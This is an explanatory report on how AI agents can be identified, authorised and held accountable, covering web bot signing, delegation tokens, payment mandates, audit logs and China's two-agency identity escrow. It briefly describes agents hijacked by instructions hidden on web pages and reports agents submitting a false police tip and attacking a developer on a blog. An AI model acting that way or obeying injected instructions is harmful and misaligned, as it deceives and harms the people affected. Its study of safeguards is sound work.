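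The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that order on 4 August 2026. It found that Amazon was unlikely to win its claim that the tool "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court considered the user, not Perplexity, to be the one accessing the site. The court also thought a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

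Amazon called the tool "uniquely reckless" and asked the full appeals court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The decision concerned only the temporary order. The lawsuit was still under way when Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026) covered the August ruling.

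Rijo's article describes agent traffic as something no statute lets websites bar. That seems too broad a reading of an early ruling by one appeals court on one kind of claim. The ruling also doesn't oblige Amazon to serve agents it can recognise.

The court's reasoning fits awkwardly with Web Bot Auth. The court regarded the user as the visitor, but if Comet signed its requests, the signature would identify Perplexity and, by design, not the user. Comet also runs on the user's computer, where a signing key would be easier to copy than on Perplexity's servers.

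Sites that can't rely on hacking law to keep agents out have more reason to use technical barriers. A reliable way to identify agents would make those barriers more precise, which worries critics of Web Bot Auth.

### Who decides which agents get in

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, accepts that sites need protection from bots that overload them. But it objects that cryptographic identification would also help sites exclude anyone they choose, including competitors and dissidents. A site could admit only bots on an approved list and charge for a place on it. Large AI companies could pay, but many researchers, archivists and startups could not.

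Several engineers raised similar concerns at the November 2025 meeting, according to minutes from the IETF (2025). Daniel Gillmor gave the example of Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products, sending a bot to check the prices a site shows anonymous shoppers. If the bot had to identify itself, the site could block it, or presumably show it different prices. Gillmor expected sites and the operators of evasive bots to keep trying to outwit each other whatever the group did. The main effect of the standard might then be "a fast lane for well-resourced providers".

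Alissa Cooper doubted that identity was a good guide to behaviour. She thought commercial operators would manage well enough and wanted the group to focus on well-meaning independent ones with few resources. Nottingham, who had proposed the group, saw advantages in identity but conceded that it could lead to centralisation, because bots build up reputations over time. A new search engine could sign every request correctly and still lose out to Google's crawler, which sites have known for decades.

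The working group's founders had anticipated the problem. An early *DRAFT Charter* stated that the design should not introduce new "choke points" around the identity of bots. The charter that the IETF approved in October 2025 is softer, committing the group to consider the burden on bots and websites, "taking care to avoid architectural bottlenecks". The word "architectural" matters because a protocol can work without a central authority while a few companies still control access in practice. The charter also commits the group to providing guidance that addresses effects on the web's openness.

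Supporters of Web Bot Auth can reasonably reply that it could make it cheaper and easier for small operators to prove their identity. At the same meeting, Meunier said that he and his colleagues also wanted bots to have fair access to the internet. Under the draft, an operator needs no approval from a central issuer and no prior agreement with each website. It can publish a key on a cheap domain, whereas a dedicated block of network addresses is expensive and takes specialist knowledge to set up.

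Their other reply is that signing is voluntary. Meunier and Major stress that a site can infer nothing about the sender from a missing signature, and that their draft gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently. This is less reassuring, because people who write a standard can't control how gatekeepers use it. Email authentication was also voluntary until Google and Yahoo began rejecting bulk mail without it. Once most well-known agents sign their requests, a site will lose little by refusing agents that don't.

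Security companies can already restrict a bot without Web Bot Auth, as Cloudflare did with Perplexity. The standard would make it easier to admit a short list of known agents and block all others.

The working group has not settled the argument. Nottingham (2025) had written in *Web Bot Auth* that the community seemed to be converging on cryptographic identity, but by the end of the November meeting one of the chairs acknowledged that many people in the room disagreed with the charter. A draft from April 2026 set out possible uses of authentication because members still disagreed about the group's scope (IETF, 2026). The July 2026 agenda gave 40 minutes to signed requests and 40 to a method that would let bots authenticate anonymously (IETF, 2026).

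Browser makers are looking for alternatives too. Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* announces an initiative to deal with abusive bots while keeping the web anonymous by default. Cloudflare is one of Mozilla's partners in the initiative.

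## Delegation credentials and payment mandates

A signed web request can show an airline which company's agent wants to buy a ticket, but not whose money the agent is spending or whether that person agreed. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a credential that would let the airline verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted what the agent is trying to do. Co-author Alan Chan also worked on agent IDs and identity binding.

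The design extends two widely used standards, OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. OAuth 2.0 lets people give one service limited access to another without sharing a password. For example, a user can let an online calendar read a flight itinerary from an airline. The calendar receives a token, a piece of data that the airline accepts as proof of permission. OpenID Connect adds another token that identifies the user. The OpenID provider is the company that checks the user's login and signs this token. Anyone who has logged in to a website with a Google account has probably used both standards.

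### Three tokens for one flight

Ana wants to fly from Madrid to Oslo and will pay at most $600. She could type her card number into her agent's instructions and tell it to stay within the budget. South and colleagues warn that her money would then depend on the agent behaving reliably and on nobody tricking it. Under their scheme, the agent carries three tokens instead:

- The user token identifies Ana. Her OpenID provider signs it after she logs in, as it would for any website.
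- The agent token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. Ana registers the agent with the provider, or the company that supplies the agent does so automatically.
- The delegation token gives the agent permission to act for Ana. She signs it herself.

A simplified delegation token could look like this:

```
user token:        hash 7c1e...
agent token:       hash e90b...
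permissions:       read Ana's calendar;
                   buy one ticket, Madrid to Oslo
limit:             600 US dollars, including fees
valid until:       Friday 11 December 2026, 18:00
revocation check:  login.example/status
signature:         Ana's
```

The two hashes tie the permission to one person and one agent. Without them, someone could take the permission Ana gave her agent and present it with another agent's token.

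Before it sells the ticket, the airline has to check that:

1. it trusts the OpenID provider that Ana used;
2. the provider really issued the user token, and the token is still valid;
3. the provider has a record of the agent, and the agent token is genuine;
4. Ana's signature on the delegation token is valid, and the key belongs to the person in the user token;
5. the hashes match the two tokens that the agent presented;
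6. the agent holds the private key that goes with its token, which it can prove by signing a number the airline has just made up;
7. the permission has not expired, and Ana has not revoked it;
8. the ticket is for a flight from Madrid to Oslo and costs no more than $600 with fees.

The airline cannot tell from these checks whether the agent has already spent the money elsewhere. Two airlines could each sell it a $590 ticket at the same moment, and both sales would pass the checks. South and colleagues suggest that agents buy through specific booking services that store the customer's card and enforce a spending limit. This works as long as one service handles everything the agent buys.

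The tokens also tie the agent to Ana only as firmly as the provider has tied Ana to her account. South and colleagues would accept an email account, a stronger digital identity or a workplace account. An employer knows who its staff are, but an email provider may know only that somebody once received a code on a phone, and such codes can cost a few cents.

### Instructions that software can't check

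Ana may have wishes that are harder to express than a price, such as a refundable ticket if it isn't much more expensive, and no unreasonable layover. An AI model can interpret such instructions, but South and colleagues consider natural language too ambiguous to be the only safeguard. They prefer structured rules about which accounts, data and services an agent may use, because ordinary software can enforce such rules the same way every time.

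They suggest combining the two. A model translates Ana's wishes into rules, such as "no layover over three hours", and she corrects or approves them. The agent can also ask her about borderline cases as they arise. But people who see too many of these requests start approving them without reading them, which South and colleagues call "prompt fatigue".

Structured limits still help if an attacker takes control of the agent, for example with instructions hidden on a web page. The attacker might get the agent to buy a terrible ticket, but not a $5,000 one from an airline that checks the token. All the signatures would be valid in either case. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) write in *AI Identity* that current methods authenticate the "container" of an identity and not its content. These methods can confirm which agent is making a request but not why.

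### A second agent joins

Ana's agent now finds that a travel agency has cheaper seats, and it asks the agency's own agent to make the booking. It should pass on only the permissions that the second agent needs:

| | Ana's agent | The agency's agent |
|---|---|---|
| May do | Read the calendar and buy one ticket | Buy one ticket |
| Limit | $600 | $550 |
| Valid until | Friday, 18:00 | Thursday, 12:00 |

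Security engineers call this scope attenuation. If P is the set of things each party may do, then:

P(agency's agent) ⊆ P(Ana's agent) ⊆ P(Ana)

The airline would have to repeat most of its checks for the new step. It would need to check that Ana's agent signed the second permission, that this permission names the agency's agent, and that none of its terms are broader than those Ana signed. It would also need to check whether Ana had allowed her agent to enlist other agents.

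Agents can exceed a budget even when each permission is narrower than the one it came from. Ana's agent, which has a limit of $600, could enlist two agencies and give each a limit of $550. Together, the agencies could then spend $1,100. To protect the budget, the limits of all the agents it enlists have to add up to no more than $600, but an airline that sees only one branch of the chain can't verify that.

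### Where the link to Ana disappears

Today the airline would probably not see this chain. In their review, Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated their agents as having separate identities. Another 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, which are passwords for programs, and the rest let agents use people's credentials. If the agency's agent used a shared key, the airline would know only that the request came from the agency. If Ana's agent logged in as Ana, the airline would not know that an agent was involved.

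OAuth extensions already improve on this for a single step by producing a token that names the user and the agent in separate fields, so the airline can see that an agent is acting on Ana's behalf. But Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed protocol that could prove, at the third or fourth step, which person had authorised which agent to do what. The only technical standard they rated as ready for use, WIMSE/SPIFFE, identifies running programs but does not deal with permissions.

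Part of the difficulty is that companies may name permissions differently. The agency might use "book economy" where the airline uses "issue ticket", and software can't tell whether one is narrower than the other unless the companies have agreed on what the terms mean. An airline may also recognise Ana's OpenID provider but have no reason to trust one that the agency uses. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft standard, adds that the rule against widening a permission is often only the issuer's own policy. An outsider then has to trust the issuer's claim that nobody broke the rule.

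The link between an agent and the person responsible for it can also break inside a single company. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced. Otsuka and colleagues complain that an agent that has logged in to an MCP server can use every tool on it, and that the record of a tool's use contains no verifiable reference to the user's consent. A July 2026 version of the protocol made six refinements to its use of OAuth and OpenID Connect, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*.

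An investigator could still ask each company in turn who had instructed it. Investigators traced the New Hampshire calls to Steve Kramer this way, through a chain of phone companies and contractors. The method relies on every company having kept good logs. In the survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 24.4% of organisations could fully see what their agents were communicating to other agents.

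Otsuka and colleagues conclude that more engineering alone will not close the gaps they found. They may well be right about an agent's intentions, but their conclusion seems too pessimistic about delegation chains. Browsers have followed chains of signed certificates for decades, and a chain of signed permissions is not very different. Companies mostly lack an agreed format and a reason to adopt it.

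### Reconstructing a bad booking

Some engineers at the IETF are working on records that would let someone reconstruct a delegation chain afterwards. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives an example much like Ana's. A user asks for a cheap flight, and the request passes from the user's agent to a booking agency's agent and then to an airline's. The user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To get a refund, the user has to find out which of the three agents made the mistake.

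In the draft's design, each party records its own part, and a shared identifier links the records. The user's side records the request and any approvals, the agents record what they did and what authority they passed on, and the airline records what it received and sold. A delegation record lists who gave authority to whom, what the authority covered and when it ended. In the draft's sample, one agent allows another to send email for just under half an hour. Separate records track changes in permission, so an auditor can work out what an agent was allowed to do at a given moment.

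If the user's agent passed along the instruction "cheap" and the agency's agent asked the airline for business class, the records would show that the request changed at the agency. To stop anyone from altering records later, the parties can register the important ones in an append-only log that someone else runs. Kühlewind and Birkholz do not trust the agent, so they want its account corroborated by independent records from the services it used. Their design does not handle a service that refuses to keep records, or operators who all collude.

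The records would also reveal a lot about users. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) gives the example of someone who needs a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview they are keeping from their employer. A full record of the instructions would include all of this, even if the website received only a search for flights. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest publishing only hashes of sensitive records and using a different identifier for each service, though this makes the records harder to link.

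A record that the agent's operator signs may not convince anybody else. In *Agent Accountability*, Mih, Sato and colleagues (2026) want evidence that a named human approved the exact action before it happened. Ana would sign the ticket details with a key on her phone. A verifier would have to reject her approval if the ticket changed, if somebody tried to reuse a one-time approval, or if she signed after the purchase.

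Mih and colleagues also separate a "verified" signature from an "accepted" one. Software can verify that a certain key signed the approval, but the airline must decide on other grounds whether the key belongs to someone it is willing to rely on. Much of their draft is still blank, including the parts on how to show what an agent was permitted to do and what it did.

### Progress at the IETF and NIST

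Kühlewind first asked the IETF for a session on this subject in May 2026. In her request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, she argued that existing logs and permission systems each capture part of what happens but can't connect a user's intention with the resulting actions across companies. She also listed six IETF efforts that overlapped with the idea. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, according to the request's history.

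The session went ahead at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco as a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF uses to test whether a topic deserves a working group. The agenda ruled out presentations of specific solutions and set aside 30 of the 90 minutes for open discussion of the scope and draft charter. The three use cases involved an ordinary user, a company setting up cloud services, and the auditing of audio and text.

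AUDIT would join many other proposals. Flanagan (2026) points out in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* that two unrelated proposals for authorising agents are both called AAuth. The IETF's OAuth group held online meetings in September to examine whether its old assumptions still suit agents that act with little human involvement, but Flanagan (2026) cautions in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that discussing a proposal doesn't make it a standard.

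AIMS (AI Identity Management System) may be the proposal that has advanced furthest. It treats an agent as another kind of running program and combines standards that companies already use. IDPro's *Assembly Required* sums up the thinking as "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed AIMS in April, it was an individual submission with a security section still marked "TODO". The IETF's working group on the identity of running programs has since adopted it.

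Some of this work leaves out the principal on purpose. *Workload Authorization Grant*, by Campbell and co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), describes how an agent on a large platform could get access to another company's service without an administrator setting up each agent by hand. The draft covers agents that act on their own behalf and excludes access on behalf of a user, though it is intended to work with delegation methods. An airline could use it to recognise an agent from such a platform, but would need something else to connect the agent to Ana.

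The US standards institute, NIST, is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper is about how organisations should identify and control agents that can enter their systems and act with little supervision, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

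It drew more than 600 formal responses, and NIST plans a project to demonstrate working methods, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* says NIST's centre has published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously. The centre builds reference designs that companies can choose to copy, so even a finished project would not oblige an airline to check anything.

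### Mandates for card payments

Payment companies have moved faster, partly because they already handle transactions between buyers and sellers. Ana's bank sees every purchase on her card, so it can enforce a total spending limit that no single airline could.

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It uses mandates, which are signed statements of what a buyer has authorised. In that first version, if Ana is there to approve the purchase, the airline signs an offer for a particular ticket at a particular price, and Ana signs the same offer on her device. If she wants the agent to buy while she is asleep, she signs her instructions and limits in advance. Her bank and the card network receive a separate payment mandate, which shows that an agent was involved and whether Ana was present.

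Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, is mainly meant to help shops distinguish approved shopping agents from unwanted bots. It uses the same kind of signed web request as Web Bot Auth. In its signed request to the airline's website, the agent states whether it is browsing or paying, and it can attach details that help the airline recognise the customer. The airline checks the signature against the keys of agents Visa has approved.

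In March 2026, Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. It builds a chain much like the one South and colleagues proposed. Ana's card provider signs a credential that contains her public key, Ana signs her limits and names the agent's key, and the agent signs the final purchase. Each party sees only the parts it needs, so the airline doesn't have to see everything Ana's bank sees.

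| Scheme | Who signs | What they sign |
|---|---|---|
| AP2, buyer present | The airline and Ana | The exact ticket and price |
| AP2, buyer absent | Ana | Her instructions and limits |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent | Its request to the airline's website |
| Verifiable Intent | The card provider, Ana and the agent | Ana's key, her limits and the final purchase |

These signatures provide different evidence. If Ana denies buying a $590 ticket, her signature on that exact ticket is strong evidence against her, unless someone else was using her phone. Her signature on a $600 limit shows only that the price was acceptable. A signed web request from the agent shows that an approved agent asked for the ticket, but not that Ana had agreed to anything.

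### Who bears the loss

Payment mandates provide evidence, but card rules and consumer law determine who pays. Both assume that a person is either making a legitimate purchase or using a stolen card.

When a thief uses a card online, the cardholder usually gets the money back. US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card at $50, and the large networks generally waive even that. The bank normally recovers the money from the shop through a chargeback. The main exception is a purchase that the bank itself confirmed with the customer, for instance through its app; the bank usually bears that loss. So if someone stole the agent's tokens and bought a ticket, the airline would probably pay unless Ana's bank had confirmed the purchase with her.

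Ana has less protection if her own agent makes a mistake. Under US law, credit card use is unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. Ana gave her agent authority. If it bought an inconvenient but genuine $590 ticket, the airline delivered what the agent ordered, and Ana may have to bear the loss or try to recover it from the agent's operator.

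A $640 ticket would be harder to classify, because the agent had authority to buy but not at that price. A mandate could make the airline worse off in this case. The airline could argue that the agent appeared to have Ana's permission if it had never seen her limit, but it could hardly argue this if it had received a signed limit of $600 and sold the ticket anyway. Merchants may therefore want some protection from chargebacks in return for checking mandates.

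This system largely leaves out the agent's operator. Card rules bind banks directly and shops through their banks, but an operator that only fills in a payment form has no contract with the network. Visa can at least stop recognising an agent it has approved, which gives operators in its scheme something to lose. Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents, and her first example is a trip that goes over budget.

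### Replayed mandates and changed details

An attacker could copy and replay a mandate, as with any signed message. The risk is greatest for permissions that Ana signs in advance, because nobody asks her again before each purchase.

In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe this and related weaknesses in payment systems generally. They run ChainIT, which develops such systems, and their paper presents the company's design. They start from the premise that a valid signature doesn't prove current authority, because Ana may have changed her mind since signing, or the agent may be using her permission for something she never intended.

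One proposal for preventing replays is to issue a separate credential for each payment. The payment system invalidates it when the payment goes through, so a copy then fails. The credential also works only in the session in which the agent received it, so a thief who intercepts it cannot use it.

An agent can also overspend without presenting anything twice if it makes two payments at the same moment. If two requests for $590 arrive together, the system may check both against the same $600 balance and approve them, so the agent spends $1,180. Blackburn and colleagues propose that the system reserve the money for each payment before approving it. The first request then leaves $10, and the second fails. This requires all requests to go through whoever keeps the balance, which suits a bank much better than a group of unconnected airlines.

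The details of a payment can also change after somebody approves it, such as when a recipient's bank account changes after a company has approved the invoice. The remedy is to have the person approve a hash of the whole transaction, including the recipient and amount, so that any material change invalidates the approval. A high-stakes purchase would also require a fresh check that the permission is still in force.

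None of this stops an attacker who persuades the agent to request the wrong thing. Blackburn and colleagues would therefore let agents propose payments but never hold the card details or execute a payment alone. A person would have to approve any payment that goes to a new recipient, is for a higher amount or cannot be reversed. This protects Ana only if she reads the approval requests, and prompt fatigue applies to payments as much as to calendars. The problems the paper describes are plausible, but a company's account of its own design is weak evidence that the remedies work at scale.

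### Why card networks can compel compliance

A shop that accepts cards has a contract with a bank or payment company, which must follow the card networks' rules. A network can fine the bank, the bank can pass the fine on, and a shop that persistently breaks the rules can lose the ability to take cards. ICANN's contracts with registrars have a similar structure, but the card networks' sanction is stronger because most shops cannot easily replace Visa and Mastercard. ICANN's main sanction was to shut down a domain name, which cost a few dollars to replace.

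The networks can also change who pays for fraud, which is gentler than refusal and often more effective. In October 2015 they pushed American shops and banks to adopt chip cards by generally placing the loss from a counterfeit card on whichever side had not upgraded. No statute required shops to buy new terminals, and a shop could decline if it was willing to bear the risk.

They could treat agents the same way. An airline could still sell to an agent without a mandate, but it would have to refund Ana if she disputed the purchase, unless it had checked her mandate. Every shop would then weigh the cost of checking against its own losses, and nobody would need to find the agent's operator before compensating the customer. Email providers have no comparable tool, since they can reject a scammer's messages but don't reimburse the victims.

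This power covers only purchases on the networks' own systems. Agents can also pay by bank transfer or with stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value. Blackburn and colleagues designed their controls to cover both, but no single company sets the rules for all these methods. If mandates made card payments much less convenient, some sellers would steer agents to other payment methods.

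Many harms involve no purchase. Claude paid nothing to submit its false tip to the Philadelphia police, and the agent MJ Rathbun paid nothing to propose code to matplotlib. When MJ Rathbun then attacked Scott Shambaugh on its blog, he had no transaction to dispute. An agent can also harass people, spread false stories or flood an office with complaints without any payment involving the victim.

An operator's own payments may still leave a trail. Rathbun's operator presumably paid for his server and at least some of the models. The companies he paid might be able to identify him from a card or bank account, but a victim would have to learn which companies they were and then persuade them to disclose his name, or a court to order it. Someone who ran a free model on a computer at home would leave even less of a trail.

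## Binding an agent to a person whose name stays hidden

An AI agent that shows every website the same ID makes it easy for those websites to combine what they know about its user. Suppose an employee of a drug company asks her agent to find a lawyer who handles whistleblower cases, look up how a regulator protects informants, and send a question to a journalist. None of these requests contains her name, but her grocery order does, and the agent uses the same ID for it. Anyone who can compare the records can work out that she may be about to report the company.

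Flanagan worries about how identifiers of this kind could affect people, including those who need help with websites because of a disability, are looking for affordable housing, or want a new contract without their current clients hearing about it. Engineers have spent years trying to limit tracking across websites, and reliable links between a person's agents could undo some of that work. Some website owners also have a commercial reason to want such links, since an agent that compares prices and pays without seeing an advert threatens their income.

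Hiding the employee's name from websites would protect her if the danger came from her employer. If she wanted to expose a government agency, she would also need to know who in the government could look up her name.

Identity escrow is one way to hide a person's name while keeping them answerable. A third party holds the name and releases it only under conditions set in advance, such as a court order. The cryptographer David Chaum argued in 1985 that transaction systems could prevent abuse without identifying everyone, and Kilian and Petrank used the term "identity escrow" in 1998. In 2006 Köpsell, Wendolsky and Federrath designed a scheme for anonymous communication in which only the police would learn a wrongdoer's name.

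### China's two-agency system

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a national system in China that applies identity escrow to AI agents. They call the method split-knowledge binding. One government agency knows a person's name but not which agents the person runs. Another knows which agents belong to the same person but not who that is. The websites and other services that deal with the agents know neither the person's name nor which agents belong to the same person.

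The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, holds the names through its national online identity service. The State Information Center (SIC), part of China's economic planning commission, holds the links to agents. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which runs the .cn domain, gives each agent an address but holds none of the binding data.

Yifan He runs Red Date Technology, which helped develop the platform and owns part of the joint venture that operates it. His co-authors work for Chinese public bodies involved in the system. Outsiders can't inspect or reproduce the system. The paper openly discusses the design's weaknesses, but it appeared in July 2026, before the planned launch, and contains no measurements.

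### Binding an agent

Suppose a woman named Lin wants an agent on her laptop to sell used cameras for her. Binding it to her takes six steps:

1. Lin opens SIC's app, which sends her to the ministry's identity service. She proves who she is there, partly with a face scan and a check that a live person is in front of the camera.
2. The ministry confirms to SIC that she is a real person and gives it a reference number for her, but not her name. SIC would get the same number for Lin every time, while any other organisation would get a different one.
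3. SIC issues Lin a digital identifier.
4. Lin installs a connector, a program from SIC that gives her agents access to the identity system. The agent has its own pair of keys and never shares the private one.
5. SIC records the agent's public key and issues a credential that links it to Lin's identifier. The credential states that the agent belongs to a verified person, and it contains neither her name nor the reference number.
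6. CNNIC gives the agent an address that looks like an email address.

Lin goes through the identity check only once. To bind another agent, she registers its key and accepts a new credential. He et al. consider this extra step useful because that is when she knowingly accepts responsibility for the agent. The process is similar for a company, except that the system checks it against the national register of organisations.

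Afterwards, the information is divided like this:

| Party | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The reference number and Lin's name |
| SIC | The reference number, Lin's identifier, and her agents' keys and addresses |
| CNNIC | Each agent's address, public key and current location on the internet |
| A service that the agent uses | The agent's address and a record of its verified calls |

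### A signed call and a trace

Lin's agent now offers a camera on a marketplace that accepts only verified agents. For each call, the agent or its connector uses the credential to generate a fresh proof that the agent belongs to a verified person. The marketplace checks the proof and keeps it. If SIC has revoked the credential, the agent's next call fails, so revocation takes effect faster than deleting a stolen key does under Web Bot Auth.

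The agent can also sign each message it sends, but He and colleagues have not settled whether it will in practice. Without those signatures, the marketplace could show that Lin's agent had made a certain call but might struggle to prove what the agent wrote afterwards. Services that don't need verified agents can accept calls without proof.

A buyer called Chen pays for the camera and never receives it. The marketplace can tell him the agent's address, but it doesn't know Lin's name. Chen goes to the police, who take the marketplace's record and order SIC to hand over the reference number behind the agent. They then order the ministry to say whose number it is:

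marketplace record → agent → reference number → Lin

Only the investigating authority sees the whole chain. SIC doesn't learn Lin's name, and the ministry doesn't learn which agent prompted the request. This system doesn't notify Lin of the trace.

### What the split protects

SIC's database groups agents under reference numbers that mean nothing on their own, and the ministry's records contain names but not agents, so a thief who copied only one of them could not link an agent to a person. The marketplace stores no names that could be stolen, unlike the websites that South Korea's real-name rule covered.

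The protection against tracking is weaker than it appears. The reference number differs from one organisation to the next, but websites never see it. They see the agent's address, which is the same everywhere, so several websites could combine their records of what Lin's agent does. Those records might identify her without any help from the government. One example, from He and colleagues, is an agent that books appointments for one household.

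Lin can reduce this risk by using different agents for different purposes, because the proofs don't reveal that two agents have the same owner. The employee in the first example could bind one agent for buying groceries and another for talking to the journalist. But SIC could still see that both belonged to the same unnamed person.

### Limits that the builders concede

The most serious limit is that both agencies belong to one state. An authority that can give orders to both can identify the owner of any bound agent. The agencies are supposed to answer only valid legal orders, but no technical barrier stops them from answering improper ones. An authority with copies of both databases could also match the reference numbers and identify every owner at once.

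He and colleagues write that identity escrow is defensible only where courts credibly constrain whoever does the tracing. Most users would want to know whether Chinese courts do, but the paper declines to say, explaining that this needs legal analysis beyond its authors' expertise. It acknowledges that a critic could describe the system as "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface". It replies that binding is voluntary and that neither agency can trace anyone alone, but neither point helps a user who has already bound an agent and mainly fears the state.

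He and colleagues argue that requiring a trace to go through two agencies at least creates two records. SIC can log which agent's reference number it disclosed, and the ministry can log which number it looked up. But no overseer can currently combine the two logs to check a trace from start to finish, because the overseer could then connect agents with names. He and colleagues suggest an independent body with the power to demand both logs, published statistics on traces, and regular reviews of who may order them. None of these safeguards exists yet. Recording the court order's number in both logs might be a partial fix, because an auditor could then match the entries without seeing the agent or the name.

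Another limit is that sub-agents using the same connector as their parent agent can share its keys, so their signatures look identical. If Lin's agent started ten helpers and one sent threats, a trace would lead to Lin but would not show which helper had sent them. This would hardly matter for finding her, but it could matter a good deal for deciding what she had done wrong, because she might have told that helper to be aggressive, or an attacker might have hijacked it. Chan and colleagues' agent IDs would distinguish the helpers.

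Chen's position is also weak. Neither he, his lawyer nor the marketplace can find out who Lin is without help. He has to persuade the police or a court to start a trace, which may be difficult when the dispute is over one camera. Someone who wants a hidden name from a domain registrar can at least fill in a form, though the registrar often refuses. In defending the restriction, He and colleagues argue that private tracing would also serve companies that want to exploit people's identities. It would serve stalkers too. The researchers accept that some readers will reject the whole model over the restriction.

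The marketplace can't ban Lin either. It can block the agent that cheated Chen, but Lin can bind a new one that looks unconnected. SIC can cut off all of a person's agents without knowing the person's name, but is supposed to do so only when an authorised government agency formally asks. He and colleagues compare this power to a kill switch and admit they haven't settled which agencies may use it or how the owner could appeal. For someone who runs a business through agents, being cut off could be as damaging as being traced.

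Some people may be unable to bind an agent. Face recognition fails more often for some demographic groups than for others, and He and colleagues don't say what someone can do if the ministry's check wrongly rejects them.

They also expect a market in verified identities, as there is for phone numbers. Someone who lends their identity to others would need to pass the face scan only once and could then bind any number of agents. Mexico, by contrast, limits each person to ten phone lines per provider.

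### Launch plans and separate standards

He and his colleagues expected the system to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026. Nobody seems to have announced a launch by early December, although a quiet or limited one is possible.

Other Chinese identity services for agents started around that time, and readers could easily mistake one of them for this system. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, began a trial in Xiamen on 18 September, after an earlier one in Beijing, according to the newspaper 厦门日报's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026). Its network registers agents, checks their identities and helps them find each other. By October, CAICT was inviting companies, universities and developers to apply for access, according to 证券时报's *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*.

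CNNIC also introduced a different platform with Alibaba Cloud and others. According to the trade site IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026), the platform relies on domain names, certificates and a public log of registrations. It therefore resembles Agent Name Service more than identity escrow.

China's GB/Z 185-2026 national standards add to the confusion. The country's market regulator published them in June 2026 so that agents from different companies could work together. Xinhua reports seven standards (卢, 2026, *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布*), covering the overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, agent descriptions, and how agents find each other, interact and use tools. Science and Technology Daily reports eight (马, *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*) but lists the same seven subjects. It says the standards are guidance documents, which companies don't have to follow,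 and that Huawei and Tsinghua University were among more than 30 organisations that helped write them.

The identity codes have attracted the most attention. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) describes a plan for one identity framework covering all agents. In July, officials held a ceremony for the first batch of more than 2,000 codes, according to the state broadcaster 央视新闻's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). Whether investigators can trace a code to a person depends on what the registrar checked. Press accounts of the standards mention traceability but do not mention dividing knowledge between two agencies.

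### Is binding still voluntary?

According to He and colleagues, no Chinese law required anyone to bind an agent through the two-agency system in July 2026. But a service could demand a credential, so people would face more pressure to get one as more services did.

The government has since moved closer to making identifiers compulsory. On 6 November the industry ministry issued a notice saying that agents that come installed on phones, tablets and wearable devices should have a unique identity code based on the national standards, according to the business newspaper 每日经济新闻's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026). The devices must also pass tests of how well the agent and device work together before they can be licensed to connect to the phone network. The ministry also wants app developers to declare whether agents may use their apps, according to Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (周, 2026).

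Neither account mentions a duty to bind the agent to a verified person, so binding through the two-agency system still appears to be voluntary. The notice also doesn't seem to cover agents that people install on their own computers, such as Lin's. But it shows how a guidance standard can gain force. A phone maker that ignored the standard would once have risked little, but now has to deal with a ministry that decides whether its phones can go on the network.

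In China, an agent on a phone may also be traceable without any new scheme, because the country requires people to register SIM cards under their real names.

### Wallets that the user controls

A 2024 European Union regulation requires member states to offer people a digital identity wallet, an app that stores signed credentials such as proof of age or a driving licence. The user decides what to show, so a wine shop could learn that a customer is over 18 without learning her name or date of birth.

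The wallets are for people and businesses. To use one for an agent, Lin would also need something like South and colleagues' delegation token.

He and colleagues see three problems with relying on wallets to hold agents' owners responsible. The user can choose to disclose nothing. An agent that makes thousands of decisions can't stop to ask its user what to reveal each time. And investigators have no built-in way to get a name if the user won't cooperate.

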